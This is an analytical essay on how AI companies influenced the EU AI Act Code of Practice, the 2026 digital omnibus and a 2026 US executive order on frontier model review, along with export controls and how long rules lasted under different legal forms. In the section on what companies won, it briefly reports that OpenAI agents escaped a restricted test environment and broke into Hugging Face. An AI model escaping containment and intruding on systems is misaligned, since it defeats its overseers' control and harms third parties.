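The Act states its duties in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or they can refuse to sign and show it some other way. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025).

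Model providers had better access to the drafting process than everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Some 350 other organizations could not attend these workshops and, according to sources, never received the minutes. At their own meetings, these organizations submitted questions in advance and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, when organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

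Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. The others did outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. There is also a practical case for separate workshops, because developers know which tests are feasible and may not want to discuss their security in front of hundreds of people, though this doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't see the minutes.

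The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to model providers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture owned Intellera, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the EU Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Most of the consultants' work was administrative, but they also reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over which arguments the drafters noticed.

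The text became noticeably weaker between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025.

| Issue | Second draft | Third draft | Who objected to the second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that providers must address | On a list of risks for potential consideration | Google and Microsoft |
| Training data from third parties | Provider must carry out copyright checks | Provider makes "reasonable efforts" to get information | Google and Microsoft |
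| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technology companies generally |

The change on discrimination is the strongest evidence of industry influence in the European record. Google and Microsoft asked for it in identical words, and the change appeared in the next draft. The companies did have a legal argument that may have convinced the drafters, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Even so, private requests rarely match the next draft so closely.

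The final Code, published in July 2025, still left discrimination off its list of mandatory risks, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code does require signatories to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. California, New York and Illinois all dropped or left out that requirement.

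In August 2025 the Commission listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha as signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft had also complained in their confidential papers that the Code went beyond the Act, but they signed anyway. Either the later changes satisfied them or the complaint was partly a bargaining position.

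Companies had power over the drafters because they could refuse to sign, and a Code that no major developer signed would have been of little use. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies further privileged access near the end of the drafting.

The U.S. government was pressing in the same direction. In 2023, under Biden, it had suggested that outside experts under the Act need only be "sufficiently" independent. Under Trump the pressure became public. Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and the administration threatened tariffs over fines on American technology companies. The U.S. Mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the Code. The press reported the letter in late April, after the third draft, so it does little to explain that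 draft unless officials had already heard the same complaints privately. The speech and the tariff threat came early enough to have influenced the draft, but neither would explain why the drafters moved discrimination in particular.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify several digital laws. Lawmakers separated the AI part so that it could pass quickly. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the parts on privacy, cybersecurity and data were still being negotiated.

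The omnibus postponed the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices got an extra year, until August 2, 2028. Generative AI systems already on the market got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated.

The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the 10^25 threshold, the duty to notify and the systemic-risk duties for frontier models unchanged. It does remove the Commission's power to approve a Code of Practice through a formal legal act. The stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect, but the change also eliminates a possible way to give the Code more weight against companies that refuse to sign.

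In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl find extensive overlap between the omnibus proposals and the industry's lobbying positions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Apple, TikTok and several trade associations rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, and that Google and Meta did not respond.

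Lawmakers instead attributed the delay to late technical standards and to many countries not yet having set up their authorities. Both problems were real. Companies have a large role in writing the standards, and an anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that the process was "so captured" that the results would betray the spirit of the Act. However, that complaint was about the content of the standards, not how long they would take.

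Europe's worries about its own competitiveness explain the omnibus better than lobbying by frontier developers does. The high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary European businesses, and those are the rules that lawmakers delayed. If OpenAI or Google had been the main force behind the package, one would expect some relief from the frontier-model duties. The U.S. government had wanted the EU to pause implementation of the Act, and it did not get that for these duties either. The omnibus even gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large platforms. (Some companies may have welcomed this, since one regulator in Brussels is easier to deal with than 27 national ones.)

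Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a company with €5 billion in turnover could owe €150 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

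Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a company's source code, model weights and every level of access that its own employees have. They can require the company to turn off logging so that it can't see how they are testing the model. If the risk is serious and urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power.

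The rules for AI systems are less complete than those for models. A draft on how long the Commission has to impose fines was open for comment until November 9, and adoption was planned by the end of the year, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

These powers depend on a small staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Voss, who in 2023 had thought Parliament's early proposal too broad, complained in the fall of 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites his remarks along with a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness had slowed implementation. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, favors strong rules, but Voss's criticism is harder to attribute to a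 general preference for regulation.

### What companies won

The five questions give a mixed result for the final texts. Companies made detailed requests and had better access than their critics, but they won only some of what they asked for.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | OpenAI, Microsoft | Granted, but with separate duties for models |
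| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly granted; lighter duties apply to the rest |
| Cover models only in high-risk uses | Google | Refused |
| Replace binding duties with self-regulation | France, Germany, Italy | Refused, though the Code is voluntary |
| Remove independent experts | Microsoft | Granted in the Act; the Code restored outside evaluators in most cases |
| Exempt models not yet on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted |
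| Remove copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; providers must publish a summary |
| Make discrimination an optional risk in the Code | Google, Microsoft | Granted |

Companies had more success changing details than changing the basic design. They did not stop the EU from regulating models directly, which OpenAI and Microsoft had argued against from the start. Their clearest successes were on discrimination and copyright in the Code, whose drafters needed companies to sign it.

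The exemption for models not yet on the market may matter most for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk, citing the New York Times, writes that it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Microsoft had asked for such an exemption in 2023. That is weak evidence that its request led to the exemption, because EU product law usually applies only once a product reaches the market, and researchers had their own reasons to want their experiments exempted.

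## Press accounts of private access: the federal order of June 2026

In Washington in May 2026, the company requests that mattered most reportedly came by telephone, hours before President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI. The leaked European papers preserve companies' requests in their own words, whereas most of what the public knows about these calls comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The draft order did leak, however, so anyone can compare it with the order Trump signed twelve days after the planned date.

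### The draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and limited access to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an order on reviewing new models, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach.

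Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a fight over who would run the reviews. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading them through CAISI, the intelligence agencies also wanted the role, and Bessent was already leading much of the response to Mythos.

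The resulting draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, mostly concerned the government's own cyber defenses. One section set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days. After that, the developer and the government would choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and help strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The draft explicitly ruled out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

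### The canceled signing

The White House shared the draft with companies late on Tuesday, May 19, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Early on Thursday, Politico still expected the order that day (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026, *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*).

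David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March but still attended briefings on the order. He had indicated that he could accept the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which combines accounts from several newspapers. Late Wednesday night he began warning that the voluntary reviews could become mandatory in practice, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

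Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it, I postponed it." He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend.

### How good is the evidence about the calls?

The evidence is strongest for Sacks. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had raised concerns about the reviews becoming mandatory, Cai (2026) reported the next day in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. The Washington Post separately described his change of mind. The accounts differ on some details (in Gizmodo's summary of Politico, he reached Trump on Wednesday night), but they agree about his objections. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes a later statement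 in which Sacks referred to discussions he had taken part in about the order's scope, which confirms his involvement but not the call.

The evidence about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. The Washington Post reported that both had also called Trump, and Semafor, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported that all three men had persuaded the White House to stop. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk called the claim false, saying that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward. Both had an obvious reason to deny it, but their denials are specific about timing, so they could be checked against phone logs. Presidential records, however, stay closed to public requests until five years after a president leaves office.

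The conduct of the two men's companies offers another clue. Musk's xAI had agreed to federal testing two weeks before the canceled signing. Meta had not, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still pressing it to submit its models in late June. Opposition to the order would therefore fit Meta's behavior better than Musk's. This is only a clue, since a company can accept tests by one agency and still dislike a wider system.

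The number of articles about the calls doesn't show how many witnesses the information came from. Kahn attributes Sacks's call to "press accounts", and SiliconANGLE relies on Politico. Two newspapers with separate stories may also have talked to the same official. Officials who had spent weeks negotiating the text had a motive to blame an outsider for its collapse, and Trump had one to present the decision as his own.

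Timing is stronger evidence here than it was for the California bills, which changed over several weeks. The White House had sent out invitations on Wednesday, and by Thursday afternoon there was no order. Sacks called during that time, and his argument about China matches the reason Trump gave. The similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because Trump had long said the same thing about regulation. An official told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, Sacks may only have reminded him of what he already thought. But Trump had been ready to sign until then, so Sacks's call probably caused the delay, though poor attendance may have contributed.

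Even so, this would not establish that the AI industry stopped the order. Sacks is a technology investor who reportedly relayed some companies' concerns. But he had also argued publicly that month that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already holding back their most dangerous models. The press accounts can't show whether he called on behalf of companies, to protect investments or because he believed what he said.

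### Two changes in twelve days

Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, as Pompilio observed the same day in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). A line-by-line comparison shows only two substantive changes.

| Provision | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
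|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director, using classified tests | Same |
| Who chooses the trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
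| Licensing requirement | Expressly not authorized | Same wording |

The cut from 90 days to 30 moved the window about four-fifths of the way to the 14 days that some companies had reportedly requested. There was also a practical case for the cut. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered, the government would have had about six models to review at any time under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window.

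The first objection attributed to Sacks, that voluntary review might turn into licensing, led to no change, and the disclaimer about licensing was already in the draft. Sacks said he had pushed for that language, which may be true of an earlier stage, and called the shorter window a "game changer". But in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". BGR's clients have an interest in such rules, but the comparison of the texts supports Cooksey's judgment.

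The change to Commerce's role appears to have come from the fight between agencies. None of the accounts mentions a company asking for it, and it gave a cabinet secretary a formal place in a process that Commerce had been struggling to keep.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's text puts the 30-day government review before release to trusted partners. Many reports described it as a review before public release. The paper adds that nothing limits how long the partner stage may last. A developer could complete the government's review in 30 days and then keep the model among approved partners for six months. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore shortened only the government's review.

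It is less clear why Trump signed the order after all. The danger from models like Mythos remained, and Bessent reportedly still wanted the order. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require testing. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published the day after the cancellation, found 79 percent in favor of government safety tests before release. Reporters described in detail who stopped the order but wrote much less about who revived it. A last-minute call to the president makes a good story, and weeks of argument by officials may give reporters little to describe, so press accounts may exaggerate the influence of people who intervene late.

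### A divided industry

According to Kahn, OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favored the voluntary reviews. OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft while other companies were trying to shorten the window. After the signing, Anthropic and Microsoft each called the order "an important step". Even if Sacks was speaking for others in the industry in May, he did not represent OpenAI or Anthropic, two of its leading developers.

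The supporters may have had commercial reasons. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos from the public, so a waiting period would have burdened it less than it would have burdened a rival in a hurry to release. Just Security argues more broadly that the order suited the leading firms, because the government would design the framework "with AI developers" and the order mentions no other group. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out of the framework may also be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other firms' models.

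The reported opposition of Musk and Zuckerberg does not fit well with the charge that regulation protects incumbents. Both run large AI developers that would have had a good chance of helping to design the framework. If the press accounts of their calls are right, companies did not split by size. The split may have had more to do with how each company expected to be treated, or with what its leaders believed about the risks.

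### Export controls and approved customers

Almost immediately after the order, the administration took stronger action separately from it, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, says that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with Bessent beforehand. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos 5.

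The order's legal basis was shaky. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but an essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and that BIS had said potential access is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have created a category of controlled exports for model weights, which might have given the administration clearer authority for the order, but Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, a year before the order.

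The account of Amazon's role has the same weaknesses as the accounts of the May calls. A reader who accepts the story about Sacks because of anonymous officials and close timing has about as much reason to take this one seriously. This account, however, describes private access leading to *more* government control. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so it is hard to guess whether its chief executive wanted this outcome.

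Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Next Web puts the number of organizations at roughly 20 and describes this as the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list. The same day, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

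Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that officials could "weaponize" the review against companies like Anthropic. Kahn had noted in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos but faced less scrutiny. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 make retaliation a less convincing explanation, though it could still have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic.

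By late June, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that these improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. One described "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the trade association SIIA said there was "a real need for a formal process".

The Next Web's headline presents this as an industry begging for rules it had paid to kill. That is partly fair, since many technology investors had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the May draft, and in 2024 SIIA had asked BIS for a lighter reporting rule rather than none. Musk may be a better example of a reversal. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September he, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were calling for more government oversight. Whether he had changed his mind depends on whether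 his denial in May was true.

One adviser to the major developers told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". They feared that pressing the White House too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. If so, a company's silence in this period is poor evidence that it was satisfied.

### A secret framework and a task force

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the review framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day officials went through it at a meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that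 Meta and Nvidia also attended and that smaller developers complained about the secrecy.

In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. Under ordinary rulemaking, the government would have answered both questions in a published proposal. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, had warned in June that classified criteria would not be open to public comment and that developers might not know in advance whether a model met them.

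Trump remained publicly hostile to regulation, and on September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Later that month he met the heads of the largest AI companies, and on October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The sequence suggests that the executives helped change his approach, but by then there had also been several hacking incidents involving AI, including the one at Hugging Face in July.

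*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has four leaders and no statutory authority. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). Industry may get a more direct role, since Clayton may allow its leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

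Stan reported that the task force's instruction to report incidents came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in mid-February 2027. No statute backs the reporting instruction, and the companies' December promises to hire auditors are also voluntary. The June export controls are still the clearest case of the administration legally binding a frontier developer.

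### Less oversight, or less predictable oversight?

The dates don't support blaming the calls in May for the confusion in June. Trump signed the order on June 2, and it gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, so their deadline was August 1. If he had signed on May 21, the deadline would have been July 20. The administration restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before either date. A 90-day window would not have helped, because the framework it would have been part of did not exist yet.

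The improvisation also began before the draft was final. Kahn reported in May that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed the White House's earlier dismissal of AI risks, which he said had meant "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Khan has an interest in defending the Biden administration's approach, but his explanation fits the dates better. If industry influence contributed to the disorder, it probably did so in earlier years, by encouraging politicians to think no permanent system was necessary.

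Whether oversight weakened depends on how one defines it. The government gained far more control over releases than it had under Biden's order, which did not let officials choose a model's customers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the new framework voluntary "in name only". But the government is now entitled to less routine information. Unlike the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, the 2026 order requires no notice of training runs, and its tests cover only hacking.

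Oversight became harder to predict. Chilson thought the order might improve on the informal approach, but noted that it sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government to give its views on who may receive the model after the 30 days. On May 26, 17 days before the export controls, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that a White House without a settled process would overreach in the next emergency.

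Just Security suggests that this kind of discretion may suit large companies that are confident of their access to the president. The private briefing in August somewhat supports this view. But the companies with the best access were also the ones whose models the government restricted. Anthropic had backed the reviews and welcomed the signed order, but ten days after the signing it faced controls on its newest models.

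## Changes of government as a test of durability

A change of government is a rough natural experiment because it changes who writes the rules while the companies, and most of what they want, stay the same. If a rule survives a year of lobbying and a new president then revokes it in the first week, the election is a more likely cause than the lobbying. The test is imperfect because companies and investors also try to influence elections, and because governments do not choose legal forms at random. Biden's officials used executive orders and agency rules largely because Congress would not pass a statute, so the measures with the least support in Congress also had the weakest legal form.

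### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, between an order on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The document's opening criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, and does not mention AI. The revocation looks more like a party undoing its predecessor's work than a response to a request from AI companies.

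The list of revoked orders was selective, however. It included an order on AmeriCorps that Biden had signed only four days earlier, but left out another January order on building data centers for AI, as *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* points out. Whoever compiled it had therefore separated the AI order that burdened developers from the one that helped them build. That suited the companies, though a Republican administration might have made the same choice without their prompting.

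The revocation ended the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and clusters. A general freeze on unfinished rules, issued the same day, stopped the BIS reporting proposal. According to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, the freeze also stopped a rule Commerce had proposed in January 2024, which would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models. That rule relied mainly on a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015. The new administration let the rule lapse even though it kept the emergency in effect, as Trump told the House in March 2025.

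No company is publicly known to have continued reporting its training runs to the US government. Developers answered the mandatory survey in 2024 but were not required to answer another. Because survey answers are confidential, outsiders can't rule out that some companies kept sharing information voluntarily. Since August 2025, an American developer may have to send the EU a notice that the US government does not require.

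Agencies kept much of the rest. Finished work, such as the standards institute's guide to managing the risks of generative AI, needed no further action. A pilot program that gives researchers computing power was due to run until January 2026. In his second AI order, on January 23, Trump told his advisers to look for actions under Biden's order that hindered the new policy, according to Hunton's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI.

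The AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, survived the change of administration because Commerce had created it under powers the department already had. Its August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the administration's 2025 action plan had Commerce continue working with frontier developers on national security risks, especially biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026. These agreements outlasted their public announcement, which Commerce posted on May 5 and had taken down by the following Monday, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

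Either side could have ended these agreements far more easily than a court or Congress could have ended a final rule. They lasted because both sides wanted them. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, had asked Congress to write the institute into law. ARI helped lead that campaign, so it had a stake in describing the institute as popular. Security officials had their own reasons to want early access to models, but the part of Biden's policy that continued was the part that large developers had openly supported.

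### A final rule that nobody enforced

BIS finished one major AI rule before Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, released on January 13, 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public commented on it.

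The control on weights used the same threshold as the reporting proposal. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, while Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license, or an exception, to copy the weights to a server abroad, but could have published them without one. An export license can't hold back a file that is already public, though, and the best-known open models of the time were below the threshold anyway.

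A company that trained and kept its model in the United States had nothing to file under the rule, so the rule was not a compute reporting requirement. It required more of companies that supplied computing power. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, they had to treat some training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could lawfully leave the country.

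Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. In a blog post that day, the company called it "unprecedented and misguided" and praised the first Trump administration's approach. Nvidia was mainly worried about chips. The rule exempted close allies from most restrictions but limited sales to much of the rest of the world. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for parts of it to be stricter.

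Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Legally, this was only a promise not to enforce, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though many reports described the announcement as a rescission. Commerce told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". In May 2026, after companies had been ignoring the Diffusion Rule for a year, GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

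Nvidia had publicly asked for this outcome months earlier, but the evidence that it caused the outcome is only moderate. Allied governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new administration was inclined to drop Biden's rules anyway, and it did not always do what Nvidia wanted. A month earlier, it had required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which cost the company billions of dollars.

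Commerce sent a draft of the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule to other agencies for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, under the draft, even close allies might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before they could buy 200,000 chips or more. Commerce gave no reason for the withdrawal. A former official attributed it to disagreement inside the administration, which is plausible, since people who had seen the draft thought it quite burdensome. The official agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) shows that the same rulemaking was meant to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule, so the withdrawal left the old text in place.

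Suspending a rule by press release also caused confusion. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without licenses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 saying that a 2023 license requirement had covered such sales all along.

Twelve days later Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. It had an existing rule controlling model weights, but it used a letter to the company instead. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the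 letter and did not need to. Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule removed most of it, including the control on weights. But the new rule also added restrictions that a chip maker in control of export policy would be unlikely to choose. It requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and for many exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written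 it.

### Durability by legal form

The Diffusion Rule suggests that a final reporting rule would not have saved compute reporting, since Trump's officials could have stopped enforcing it with another press release. Finishing the rule late might even have done harm. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning new rules, including those issued near the end of the previous Congress, and any final reporting rule would have come late enough for a Republican Congress to review. If Congress had overturned it, the agency could not have reissued it, or issued one substantially like it, without new legislation.

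| Measure | Legal form | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Trump revoked it on his first day | Not quite 15 months |
| Compute reporting by developers | Proposed rule | Trump's freeze stopped it | Never took effect |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Proposed rule | Trump's freeze stopped it | Never took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | Commerce declined to enforce it, then removed most of it | 22 months on the books; compliance never enforced |
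| Replacement for the Diffusion Rule | Unpublished draft | Commerce withdrew it | 15 days under review |
| Controls on Anthropic's models | Letter to one company | Commerce lifted them | 18 days |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | Three more companies joined | Continuing |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Federal officials oppose it | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act duties on frontier models | EU statute | Lawmakers left them alone in the 2026 omnibus | In force since August 2025 |

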